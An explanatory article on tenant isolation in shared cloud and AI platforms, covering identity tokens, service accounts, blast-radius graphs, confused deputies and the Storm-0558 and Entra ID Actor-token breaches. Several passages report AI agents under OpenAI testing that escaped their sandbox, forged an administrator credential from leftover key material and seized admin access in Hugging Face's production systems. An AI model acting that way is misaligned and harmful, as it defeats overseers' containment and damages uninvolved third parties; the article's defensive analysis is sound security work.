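# Cross-tenant isolation in shared AI and cloud infrastructure, and how identity failures break it

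## What is a tenant, and what keeps tenants apart?

Cross-tenant isolation keeps each customer of a shared computer system from reading, changing or disrupting what belongs to the others. Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google sell computing on machines that many customers use at once, and so do companies that host AI models, often on those same clouds. Sharing makes the service cheap, and customers accept it because the provider promises that other customers cannot reach them.

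A tenant is a customer, or a separate unit within one, whose data and workloads share infrastructure with those of others. The provider decides what counts as a tenant. Microsoft's *Tenancy models for a multitenant solution* gives the example of a business that counts as several tenants because its divisions have different requirements, or because it wants to keep its development and production systems apart. In a music service, a family might be one tenant. Confusingly, a tenant in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, is a directory of accounts, and Microsoft cautions that the two concepts differ.

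Every tenant's resources depend on a control plane, the provider's systems that create, configure and manage them. When a customer starts a machine or deploys a model, the control plane carries out the request. The tenant's own programs then run in the data plane. Because one control plane usually serves many tenants, it needs rights over all of their resources.

### Dedicated, pooled and mixed arrangements

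A provider can give each tenant its own copy of everything, put all tenants on one copy, or mix the two. AWS's *SaaS Tenant Isolation Strategies* (2020) calls these arrangements silo, pool and bridge.

Dedicated resources make the boundary between tenants easy to describe and enforce. A failure probably affects only one tenant, no tenant can take up another's processor time, and each customer's costs are easy to identify. But each tenant needs its own infrastructure, so Microsoft estimates that 100 tenants probably cost about 100 times as much as one, and much of that capacity sits idle for part of the day. Administrative work also grows with the number of tenants. AWS thinks 20 separate accounts may be manageable, but a thousand would start to cause problems.

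Pooling has the opposite effects. Capacity follows the combined load, and each update, including a faulty one, reaches every customer. Isolation is harder because the operator cannot rely on separate networks or accounts and has to enforce separation inside shared components. Most real systems therefore mix the two approaches. Tenants may share a web front end but have separate databases, or most customers may share an installation while a few pay extra for their own. Some companies do not advertise that premium option because they fear too many customers would choose it.

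Even when each customer has a dedicated stack, AWS counts the stacks as a single service if they share identity, onboarding, deployment and operations. A customer with its own machines, network and database may therefore log in through the same identity system as every other customer.

### The boundaries, from the machine up

An isolation boundary is any mechanism meant to stop one tenant from reading, changing or disrupting what belongs to another. The lowest-level boundary in common use is the virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel (the core of an operating system). Software called a hypervisor, with help from the processor, keeps virtual machines apart, so code that has taken full control of one still cannot access another's memory or files.

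A container is lighter than a virtual machine. It packages a program with its files and hides other programs from it, but all containers on a machine share one kernel. This separation stops ordinary programs from interfering with each other, but it may not stop hostile code, since a kernel flaw or a careless setting can let that code reach the host machine and whatever else runs there. Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* rates containers as a weaker boundary than virtual machines and recommends adding a sandbox around untrusted code.

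Many cloud and AI platforms run large numbers of containers with Kubernetes, an open-source system that groups containers into pods and places the pods on worker machines called nodes. The nodes and their control plane form a cluster. Administrators can divide a cluster into namespaces, such as one per tenant, and write access rules that confine each user or program to its own namespace. These rules stop one tenant from listing or altering another's objects, but two tenants' pods can still run on the same node. AWS's *Tenant Isolation*, a guide for its managed Kubernetes service, says that namespaces and access rules create only "the semblance of multi-tenancy" and that the cluster is the one strong boundary. An intruder who reaches a node can read the secrets mounted there and impersonate the node's agent to move further. Giving each tenant separate nodes reduces what such an intruder finds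 at first, but the nodes still share a control plane. Separate clusters avoid this, but each needs its own control plane, and other tenants can't use its spare capacity.

Network rules determine which machines may open connections to which, and they stop a compromised program from connecting to another tenant's database. Private virtual networks separate whole groups of machines in the same way. Within a Kubernetes cluster, however, every pod can by default connect to every other pod, without encryption. Administrators can restrict this traffic with network policies, but Kubernetes ignores those policies if the cluster's network plugin does not support them, so a correct rule can have no effect.

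Giving each tenant a separate database, bucket or disk volume stops a faulty query from returning another tenant's records, because the store contains none. This separation fails if a volume passes from one tenant to the next with its contents intact. Encrypting each tenant's data with a different key adds a further barrier, because someone who obtains the wrong file or a raw disk cannot read it. A managed key service can hold these keys without separate hardware for each tenant, as the consultancy The Scale Factory points out. Separate keys don't protect against an application that has permission to use every tenant's key, and a pooled application may well need that permission.

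The tenant filter is the top layer of isolation. In a pooled database, all tenants' rows share the same tables, and each row has a tenant identifier, which AWS's *SaaS partitioning models* calls a partitioning key. The application adds a condition to each query so that it returns only the current tenant's rows. This keeps tenants' data separate within a shared table as long as every developer remembers to include the condition in every query. AWS considers it unrealistic to rely on this and recommends applying the condition through a shared mechanism outside the developers' view.

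A hypervisor separates two machines regardless of who owns them, but access rules, storage permissions, encryption keys and the tenant filter each work only if the system correctly identifies whose request it is handling.

### Authentication, authorisation and the token

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation decides what that person or program may do. AWS stresses that neither amounts to isolation. A customer can log in properly, be authorised to open the invoices page, and still receive another customer's invoice because the code behind the page fetched the wrong row.

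After a user logs in, an identity provider issues a token, a signed and usually time-limited credential that the user's software attaches to each request so the user doesn't have to re-enter a password. The most common format, the JSON Web Token, has a header that identifies the signing key and algorithm, a body of statements called claims, and a signature. The issuer signs with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so any service can verify a token without contacting the issuer. Anyone who steals the private key can forge tokens that pass this check.

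| Part of the token | What it holds | What the receiving service must check |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The identity system that issued it | The service trusts this issuer, and the signing key belongs to it |
| Audience | The service for which it is meant | It names this service and no other |
| Tenant | The customer to which the bearer belongs | It matches the tenant that owns the requested data, and fits the issuer |
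| Expiry | The moment at which it lapses | That moment is still ahead, give or take a few minutes for clock error |
| Signature | A cryptographic seal over header and body | It verifies with the issuer's current public key, under an algorithm the service allows |

*JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015), the base standard, makes issuer, audience and expiry optional, and its list of registered claims has no tenant field. Providers add the tenant themselves, so software can comply with the standard without checking it.

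A token's audience matters because services pass requests to one another. A service that legitimately receives a token could present it to a second service and try to get in as the user. *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026), a draft revision of the guidance for developers, calls this a substitution attack. Where one issuer serves several applications, the draft requires each to reject any token whose audience is missing or wrong. An application that skips the check can become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its broad rights for someone who lacks them.

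A valid signature on a token does not prove that the signing key was valid for the token's tenant. Some of the public keys that Microsoft publishes are valid for any organisation's directory, and others only for a single one, such as the directory that holds all personal consumer accounts. A service must therefore also check that the key's permitted issuer, the issuer in the token and the tenant ID all agree, which Microsoft describes as a chain of trust.

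Microsoft tells developers to compare the tenant ID in the token with the tenant ID under which they stored the data. It warns against using email addresses to decide access, because a tenant's administrators can sometimes change them at will. Checking only the tenant ID could also admit every program registered in the customer's directory, along with the customer's staff.

Access tokens expire, which limits the damage if one is stolen. Microsoft's last between 60 and 90 minutes by default, 75 on average, though some long-lived ones last 20 to 28 hours. Until a stolen token expires, the thief can usually use it as freely as its owner.

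### Identities for programs

Programs need identities too. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* defines a service account as an account used by an application or machine rather than a person. It has no password, and a program that authenticates as the account can reach everything the account can. Google Cloud notes that the account is also a resource others can have access to, so permission to use a powerful account can give someone the same access as the account itself. AWS's nearest equivalent is the role, a set of permissions that a machine or program takes on through temporary credentials.

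Customers create some service accounts, and the provider creates others, called service agents, to act on customers' behalf. These accounts can have broad permissions. Google Cloud has long given certain automatically created accounts its Editor role, which it describes as highly permissive. According to Google Cloud, the accounts that applications use do not get this role by default in organisations created after 3 May 2024. One of Google Cloud's own service agents still receives it automatically in projects created before April 2026.

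Developers used to give programs credentials by pasting long-lived keys into code or configuration files. The metadata service replaced that practice by letting software on a cloud machine fetch temporary credentials for the machine's role from a fixed local address. According to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, new credentials are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

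The original design rested on the assumption that whatever could reach the address was software on the machine, and so was entitled to the credentials. That assumption fails when a proxy is badly configured or a web application fetches addresses on a stranger's behalf. AWS responded in 2019 with a second version, which it described in *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*. This version requires software to open a session first, and by default the reply carrying the session secret cannot travel more than one network hop, so it does not leave the machine. Containers can sit one hop further away. According to AWS's *IMDSv2*, the company's own 2023 Linux image requires the second version but raises the limit to two hops so that containers work. A container on such a machine may then be able to obtain the machine's credentials.

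### One request, from login to answer

Suppose a company uses a hosting platform to fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own data, and an employee then asks the model a question. The request path below is a composite, and real platforms differ in order and detail.

1. The employee logs in, and the identity provider issues a token that carries the company's tenant ID. Checked, and everything afterwards relies on it.
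2. The platform's front door verifies the signature, issuer, audience and expiry, and reads the tenant. Checked.
3. The platform decides whether this user may call this model. Checked if the code compares the model's owner with the tenant in the token, assumed if it treats knowledge of the model's name as proof of ownership.
4. A lookup table shows which deployment holds the company's model, and the front door forwards the request with a tenant identifier attached. AWS describes this context as flowing through all later interactions. Unless the services further in verify the token again, they take the identifier on trust. Assumed.
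5. The model server fetches the company's model files under its own service account. The storage system authenticates the server, and knows nothing of the employee. Assumed.
6. The processor works through the question in a batch with other customers' questions. Only the serving software's bookkeeping keeps them apart. Assumed.
7. If the application looks up documents or earlier conversations, it adds a tenant filter to the query. The database returns whatever the query asks for. Assumed.
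8. The platform matches the answer to the waiting request by a request number and sends it back. Assumed.

The strict checks cluster at the entrance, where an error in the tenant's identity would carry through all the later steps.

### Why AI platforms are a hard case

An outsider who wants to run code on an ordinary web service must first find a flaw, but AI platforms run customers' code as part of their business. Training jobs and notebooks do this openly. Model files often do it less visibly, because Python's pickle, a common format for them, can execute instructions when a program loads the file, as Python's documentation warns. Some datasets also come with loading scripts that run code. Safer formats that hold only numbers exist, but the older ones remain widespread. *AI/ML Services Attack Surface*, a chapter in the textbook Attacking Cloud Service Providers, concludes that the only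 remaining question is what the customer's code can reach once it runs.

The second difficulty is the graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) report in the survey *LLMs in Cloud* that reserving a whole GPU for one service often leaves computing power idle when memory runs out, or the reverse. A long conversation can take up tens of gigabytes of a GPU's memory, mostly in a cache of intermediate results for text the model has already read. Starting a model from nothing takes tens of seconds to minutes, so using a fresh machine for each request is unattractive. Platforms therefore have strong reasons to put many tenants on one GPU and to reuse cached results. The survey lists leakage of prompts between tenants among the risks. One proposed remedy is confidential computing, which uses hardware to shield data during processing.

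A platform that builds, stores and deploys models for its customers also needs an identity of its own that can read storage and start machines. The textbook chapter describes platforms that run a customer's training job under such an identity, often with rights over a whole project or account. The metadata service gives that identity's credential to the software on the machine, which on these platforms includes the customer's code. Researchers have used such combinations of customer code and provider rights to reach other customers on commercial platforms.

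## Why does one weak identity control defeat several boundaries at once?

Storage permissions, encryption keys and the tenant filter are all boundaries that restrict access based on identity, but they depend on another system to establish that identity. An intruder who presents someone else's valid credential therefore gets through all three, even though each applies its rules correctly.

One weak identity control can defeat several boundaries because they rely on the same identities or credentials. A weakness where an organisation issues, stores or first checks these is called an upstream identity gap, and every system that relies on them inherits it.

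A weak identity control does not defeat some barriers, such as the hypervisor, and a thief cannot use a stolen token without a network route to the service that accepts it. But to be useful, a customer's machine has to fetch models, read storage and answer requests, and identity controls govern most of those connections.

### Four kinds of gap

The most familiar gap is a stolen or forged credential. Forgery is usually worse than stealing a single token, because an intruder with a stolen signing key can make tokens for any user the key covers. In 2023, the intruders Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged tokens with one of the company's own keys. *Every credential was a read* (2026), from the identity-security vendor Delinea, calls a stolen signing key a "credential factory" and describes replacing it as the only remedy. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)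 reports that a model in one of OpenAI's test runs found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind, and used it to create a new administrator credential.

A service can also verify a token's signature and expiry time without comparing the token's tenant with the owner of the data, which lets one customer's valid token open another customer's records. A flaw of this kind in Microsoft's Entra ID became public in 2025. Replacing credentials doesn't help, because the next valid token also works.

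A genuine credential that passes every check can still defeat several boundaries if it grants too much access. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had given an internal connector a single credential with full administrator rights on many Kubernetes clusters. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, entered Hugging Face's live systems and took this credential. Delinea reports that the credential made them administrators of two clusters within one second. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirmed unauthorised access to several credentials used by its services.

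The last gap is a credential that stays valid too long or that nobody can revoke. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes intruders who entered a company's systems in late 2025 with AWS keys that had probably leaked in a 2022 security incident at a password-management provider. In January 2026, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, retested the valid secrets it had first found in 2022, and 64% still worked. Secrets that a scanner can find may be worse kept than most, so the share among all credentials could well be lower. Short-lived tokens have a milder form of the problem, because a service that verifies them without contacting the issuer will keep accepting a withdrawn token until it expires.

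The four gaps need different repairs. Replacing stolen keys stops an intruder from using them but doesn't fix an incomplete check. Shorter lifetimes make old leaked credentials useless, but an intruder who still controls the machine can collect the next credential when the old one expires. Narrower rights help in nearly every case because they limit what a credential can access, however the intruder got it.

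### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Engineers in other fields call one fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure, and they do not count those safeguards as independent. A second backup pump adds little protection if it shares a power supply with the first. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on methods for dealing with such failures, starting with the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975.

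Suppose an intruder must get past n layers to reach another tenant's data. Layer i fails on its own with probability pᵢ, and all the layers rely on one credential, which an intruder obtains with probability c. Either the credential falls and every layer opens, or it stays safe and the layers must all fail separately. The probability of a breach is therefore

P = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If three layers each fail 5% of the time, independently of one another, they all fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125%. If they also share a credential that has a 1% chance of compromise and would defeat all three, that probability rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125, or about 1.01%. This is about 81 times higher, almost entirely because of the credential.

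The effect grows with the number of layers. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of MIT course notes, gives the example of ten components that each fail 1% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. A shared cause with a probability of 10⁻⁴ raises that chance to about 10⁻⁴. According to the notes, redundancy is of little benefit in this situation.

By this formula, adding a fourth 5% layer that relies on the same credential lowers the breach probability only from 1.01% to 1.00%, while halving the chance of credential compromise lowers it to 0.51%. Making one of the three existing layers independent of the credential helps most, for instance with a network rule that blocks the intruder whatever token they present. An intruder with a stolen credential then has only a 5% chance of getting past that layer, and the total falls to about 0.06%.

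These percentages are illustrative. The formula assumes that the credential opens every layer completely, so it overstates the risk when the credential opens only some of them, as the network rule shows. It also assumes that the layers fail independently when the credential is safe. They may not if one team configured them all from the same faulty template, in which case the true risk is higher. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI lists as one lesson that security controls must be "independent of one another".

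### One credential for a thousand workloads

The size of c depends partly on how many programs hold the credential, since each copy is another chance to leak it.

Suppose a platform runs 1,000 workloads, one per tenant, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking its credential in a given year. If every workload has its own credential, and that credential opens only its own tenant's data, the expected number of exposed tenants that year is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.

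If all 1,000 workloads share one credential with rights over every tenant's data, a leak from any of them exposes all 1,000 tenants. Each workload has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the credential, so the chance that none does is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The credential therefore leaks with probability 63%, and the average number of exposed tenants is 632, compared with one when each tenant has a separate credential.

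The chance that something leaks is 63% whether or not the operator shares a credential, so an operator who shares one may see no difference for a long time.

The calculation assumes that leaks are independent. If all the workloads instead ran the same flawed software, they would leak together or not at all. Each arrangement would then have a 0.1% chance of exposing every tenant, so the average would be one exposed tenant with or without sharing. Real platforms probably fall between these two cases, since their workloads have some software in common but differ in what customers load into them.

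The calculation also assumes that the shared credential has full rights. If it opened only 50 tenants' data, the average would be about 32. Operators can instead split tenants into smaller groups with one credential each. With 20 groups of 50 tenants, the average is about 49. Shorter lifetimes help too, because a leaked credential is useful only until it expires.

Delinea points out that when many clusters use the same credential, investigators can't tell from the credential which cluster made a given request. In OpenAI's research environment, many workloads similarly shared one credential for an internal store of software packages. OpenAI removed it from new workloads in July 2026, after agents had used it to gain administrator access.

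### Blast radius as reachability

An intruder can often use one credential to obtain another, but both calculations treat a credential as opening a fixed set of things. The blast radius of a component or credential is everything that becomes reachable once it is compromised. A convenient way to work it out is to draw a graph with a point for each system and each credential. An arrow runs from a system to every credential an intruder could read there, and from a credential to every system it opens. The blast radius of a point is every point reachable from it by following arrows.

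Here is a small invented platform in which tenant A's code runs on worker A and tenant B's code on worker B.

| From | An intruder reaches | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Worker credential | The worker needs it to do its job |
| Worker credential | Tenant A's files, secret store | Its permissions cover both |
| Secret store | Database password, deployment key | The operator keeps both there |
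| Database password | Database of all customers | It is the login for that database |
| Deployment key | Worker B | It can install software on any worker |

No single line in the table lets tenant A access tenant B, so an administrator who reviewed the permissions one at a time might approve them all. Yet worker A's blast radius covers the other seven items in the table, including the customer database and worker B. Moving from one compromised system to others in this way is called lateral movement.

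If the operator moves the database password somewhere safer, five items remain in reach, including worker B. If the operator instead revokes the worker credential's access to the secret store, only the credential itself and tenant A's own files remain in reach.

The Hugging Face intrusion involved a much larger secret store. Delinea describes one production object that held 136 keys, so a single read permission gave access to all of them. One key enrolled new devices in the company's private network, and another was the connector credential with administrator rights.

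A graph like this can show too many paths or too few. It treats every arrow as certain, though a credential may have expired or may work only from certain addresses. Address checks would have mattered at Hugging Face, where the agents used a machine's temporary credentials from outside hosting companies and nothing checked that the requests came from that machine. The graph also leaves out paths its makers don't know about, such as one opened by a software flaw they haven't found.

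### The confused deputy

An intruder without a credential can sometimes succeed by getting a program that holds one to use it on the intruder's behalf.

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use in a system directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to files there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

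The operating system correctly identified the program making the request, and nobody had stolen or forged anything, but the user running the program had no right to that file. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file.

The obvious patches don't work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output into the system directory, but some users might have legitimate reasons to put it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to keep a list of them up to date. Hardy also observes that the debugging code was correct when written and became wrong when somebody granted the licence. A review of the code alone would therefore have missed the fault.

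Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but soon found programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no capability for the billing file would have none to give. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different systems, which fits Hardy's view that access lists can't solve the problem.

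In the cloud, the deputy is often one of the provider's own services. It has permission to work with many customers' resources, and a customer who can configure it may be able to make it use that permission on another customer's resources. AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention*, in the documentation for its activity-logging service, warns of this risk. For example, the owner of a storage bucket may allow requests from the logging service without specifying whose logs to accept. AWS recommends adding conditions to the bucket's policy that name the account and the resource for which the service must be acting.

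These conditions supply a record of the person or customer behind the request, which Tymshare's operating system lacked. But they are closer to Tymshare's patch than to capabilities, because the owner has to remember to add them. A missing condition leaves the bucket open, just as a missing tenant filter leaves a table open.

AI platforms have confused deputies too. A model server is one if it fetches customers' files under its own service account and will fetch any file a request names. In the graph, the blast radius of each tenant who can control what such a server fetches includes everything the server can open.

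### Is identity really the root cause?

A competing explanation is that code execution is the root cause. On this view, an intruder who can't exploit the software or run anything on the machine can't reach the credentials, so the flaw that let them in matters more than the credentials they used afterward.

Breach statistics disagree about how intruders first get in. The three sets of figures below come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on almost a hundred contributors, and from Google Cloud's report, which gives one count for Google's own cloud and another for cases handled by Mandiant, its incident-response business.

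| Count | Cases | Software flaws | Credentials or identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | 19,905 breaches, excluding errors and insider misuse | 31% | 13% |
| Google Cloud, own platform | A subset of observed incidents, second half of 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% |
| Google Cloud, Mandiant's cases | Incidents in major cloud and hosted-software environments, second half of 2025 | 2% | 83% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each count includes. Google's platform figures cover customers who run their own, often unpatched, applications on its machines, and its credential category means weak or absent credentials. Mandiant's cases include hosted software, where the customer has no server to patch and an intruder is likely to get in through an account. Many of its cases involve deception by phone and email or tokens stolen from suppliers.

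Even within one dataset, credential abuse's share of breaches depends on how it is counted. Descope (2026), which sells login software, points out that Verizon's new category for intruders who win trust with an invented story absorbed some of the credential cases. Credential abuse would have been the way in for 16% of breaches under the old categories, and it appears at some stage of the attack in 39%, more than any other method. Sources also disagree about the trend. Verizon found software flaws gaining on credentials, while the security company Darktrace found attackers moving the other way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers* (2026).

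The larger problem for cross-tenant isolation is that these counts mostly record how outsiders got in, whereas a tenant of an AI platform is already inside. The chance of reaching another tenant is the chance of running code on the platform multiplied by the chance of getting from there to the other tenant. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of finding a usable flaw in an ordinary web service, and the credentials on the machine lead to other customers half the time. The intruder then has a 1% chance of reaching another customer. On a platform whose business is running customers' code, the first factor is 100%, so the chance rises to 50%. Fixing flaws at the entrance can't reduce it, so the operator has to make it harder to get from running code to another tenant.

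The second factor is only partly about identity. If a tenant's code escapes its container through a flaw in the shared kernel, it can read the memory of other tenants on the same machine without any credential. The code-execution explanation is correct for these cases, and narrower permissions would not prevent them.

Commentators on the Hugging Face intrusion have mostly emphasised identity failures. GitGuardian argues that a code-execution flaw let the agent in, but that standing credentials caused the serious damage. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* largely agrees about the exposed service credentials, but recommends isolating whatever executes code as well as limiting machine identities. Delinea goes furthest, concluding that the agent never had to defeat an authentication control. It divides the agent's escalation into twelve steps and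 classes ten as reads and the other two as making tokens from material already read.

GitGuardian and Delinea both sell remedies for credential problems, and Delinea's count favors its thesis. One of the twelve steps used a template flaw to run the agent's own code inside a production worker, which is hard to describe as reading a credential. But the agent's earlier way in doesn't fit the rival account well. It required a software flaw in how the worker handled uploaded data files, but that flaw disclosed the worker's credentials without running any code.

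On OpenAI's side, the two causes were even harder to separate. The shared credential for the package store did not carry administrator rights, but a flaw in the store's token renewal function made it accept a forged token and return a valid administrator token. According to OpenAI, the agents needed the shared credential to exploit the flaw. Because this was a software vulnerability inside an identity control, statistics that count each breach as either a software vulnerability or an identity failure will misclassify it.

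Removing one cause at a time would give better evidence. An operator could set up four copies of a platform, combining normal or hardened isolation around tenant code with normal or tenant-limited credentials inside it. Testers with an ordinary tenant's ability to run code would then try to reach other tenants on each copy, and the operator would count how many they reached. If limiting the credentials brings that number close to zero even under normal isolation, identity causes most of the harm, but if the testers still get across, for example through the kernel, it doesn't. Investigators could apply a similar test to past breaches by deleting each stolen credential from the attack graph and checking whether any other tenant remains reachable.

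The Hugging Face intrusion allows a rough version of this comparison because the same agents met controls of very different quality. The connector credential gave them administrator rights over most of the clusters that used it. The machine's own role had narrower rights, and Delinea reports that these limits blocked every attempt to change cloud resources, though the agents had marked the destructive requests as trial runs that would have changed nothing anyway. Hugging Face's main production database stayed out of reach because its network accepted connections only from approved addresses, so a stolen password would not have been enough to get in.

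## What happened when cloud identity systems themselves failed?

The credentials that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face were genuine. The Storm-0558 intrusion of 2023 and the Entra ID flaw of 2025 involved a more basic failure, in the software that issues and checks tokens for Microsoft's cloud. Other intruders have gone through suppliers, stealing tokens that customers had granted to a chat tool in 2025 and an AI office tool in 2026.

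### A consumer key that opened enterprise mail

Microsoft runs separate identity systems for consumers and for organisations, and each signs tokens with its own keys. In May 2023 the hacking group Storm-0558 began reading mail with tokens it had forged using a consumer key from 2016. The main public account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which links the group to the Chinese government.

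The key still worked because Microsoft had postponed its retirement, planned for March 2021, when it ran into trouble strengthening the consumer system. Microsoft's enterprise system replaced keys automatically, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and only rarely. They stopped altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. They had no alerts about the age of the remaining keys.

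Even a working consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes. But customers had asked for a single place where their software could find the public keys for both the consumer and enterprise systems, and Microsoft provided one without adequately updating the software libraries that had to tell them apart. Microsoft's enterprise mail service therefore accepted a valid signature from either system without checking which one the key belonged to.

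The key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. The intruders entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. They read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes they limited their targets to avoid detection. The key could also have given access to other applications that rely on Microsoft's logins, but Microsoft is confident from its logs that the intruders used it only on mail.

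The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, when its security staff noticed odd access to its mail systems. The next day they received several alerts from "Big Yellow Taxi", a rule they had written to detect unusual mailbox access. The rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft. The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any other victims had. The Commerce Department learned a week later that it was also a victim, but it could not fully examine the earlier activity because Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for customers without that licence.

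The forged tokens made it look as if someone had stolen a real user's login, so Microsoft initially suspected infected devices or stolen credentials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre acted on that advice and spent two days collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could. On 26 June Microsoft realised that its identity system had never issued the tokens.

Between 24 June and 3 July Microsoft revoked the key, corrected the software that checked tokens, and replaced its other signing keys with new ones from the enterprise system, which it considered safer. The Board dates the revocation to 24 June, which is odd because it says Microsoft recognised the forgery two days later. The intruders turned to phishing almost immediately, so they had probably lost their only way in. Revocation also made the remaining victims easier to find, because Microsoft's own systems no longer used the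 key and anything newly signed with it had to be a forgery.

Microsoft has not established how or when the group obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including one in which the intruders had a quantum computer that could break the encryption. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) proposed that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. The dump would have moved from the isolated signing network to a less protected debugging environment, where the group could have read it through an engineer's account it had taken over in 2021.

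Microsoft had not found any crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly on 12 March 2024, a week before the date on the Board's report. Microsoft still considers it most likely that operational mistakes let the key leave the signing environment. The engineer's account is a real lead because the group did use it inside Microsoft's network, but no direct evidence connects the two intrusions. It is also not known whether the group took other keys. The Board considered the loss far more significant because its cause is unknown, which leaves Microsoft unable to tell whether it has fixed the weakness.

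Three of the four identity gaps contributed to this breach: a forged credential, an incomplete check, and a key that stayed valid too long. Fixing either of the last two would have protected the State Department. If Microsoft had been replacing its consumer keys, the 2016 key would no longer have been valid by 2023, and if enterprise mail had rejected consumer keys, the intruders could have read only personal accounts. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It cited, among other things, a separate breach disclosed in January 2024 that started in a test tenant.

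### An interface that accepted the wrong tenant's tokens

Microsoft's services often act on a user's behalf. When someone creates certain kinds of group through Exchange, for instance, Exchange has to make the change in the organisation's Entra ID directory. Microsoft used an undocumented internal credential, the Actor token, for this work. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) explains that Entra ID signed the Actor token, but the service holding it then named the user it was acting for in an unsigned wrapper. Anyone with an Actor token could therefore impersonate any user to the service the token was meant for. The token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it.

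The design made sense only if Microsoft's services alone held these tokens. Dirk-jan Mollema, who runs the Dutch firm Outsider Security, found that a customer could obtain one in its own tenant.

That should still have confined the damage to the customer's own directory. But Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing directories, did not check that a token came from the tenant named in the request. An intruder could have used a token from a trial account to act as a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a directory, in another organisation's directory. The intruder could then have granted themselves access to that organisation's Microsoft 365 mail and files and to whatever it ran on Azure.

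Mollema believes the flaw exposed every Entra ID tenant except probably those in national clouds, which Microsoft runs separately for some governments and countries. National clouds have their own signing keys, but he had no access to one and could not test it. Organisations often have guest accounts in each other's directories, and he estimated that an attacker could have used these links to gather, within minutes, what they needed to compromise most tenants. He tested the individual steps only on his own tenants. Customers couldn't have protected themselves, because Actor tokens bypassed the policies organisations use to restrict logins.

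Mollema found the flaw by accident in July 2025 while preparing conference talks. He had changed the tenant in a test request and expected a refusal, but the response suggested that the interface had accepted the token. He reported it to Microsoft on 14 July. Microsoft released a fix worldwide on 17 July and confirmed on 23 July that it had resolved the problem. On 6 August it added a second barrier that stopped customers from obtaining Actor tokens for this interface in the way he had. It listed the flaw publicly on 4 September as CVE-2025-55241, its number in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and Mollema published his account on 17 September.

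Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) stated that customers did not need to take any action. On 18 September, the company changed its assessment of the attack's complexity from high to low, and the vulnerability now has the maximum severity score of 10.

The advisory marks the flaw Mollema found as not exploited, and Tom Gallagher of Microsoft's security response centre told The Stack that the company had found no evidence of abuse. Customers have little means of checking this themselves. Issuing an Actor token left no log, and any log would have been in the intruder's tenant. The old interface did not log individual requests either, so an intruder could have read a directory's users, groups, settings and device recovery keys without leaving a trace visible to the victim.

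Changes were easier to detect because they usually produced an entry in the victim's audit log. The entry looked at first like the work of a real administrator, but it paired the administrator's login name with the display name of a Microsoft service such as Exchange. Mollema published a search for this mismatch, so customers can at least look for past tampering.

Microsoft's internal telemetry is the only evidence of whether anyone used the flaw to read data. The more abuse the telemetry would have caught, the more reassuring it is that it shows none. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 5% chance that someone had used the flaw. If the telemetry would reveal nine out of ten such cases, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If it would reveal only one in five, the chance is still about 4%. The advisory gives no indication of which detection rate is closer to the real one.

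Mollema blames the missing check for the cross-tenant access, but also thinks Actor tokens should never have existed. Six days before his report, Microsoft (2025) described how it was already removing high-privilege access between its own services, and by then it had dealt with more than 1,000 cases, according to The Stack. Gallagher said the company sped up this work after the report. Mollema complains that Microsoft has not disclosed how many services still use Actor tokens.

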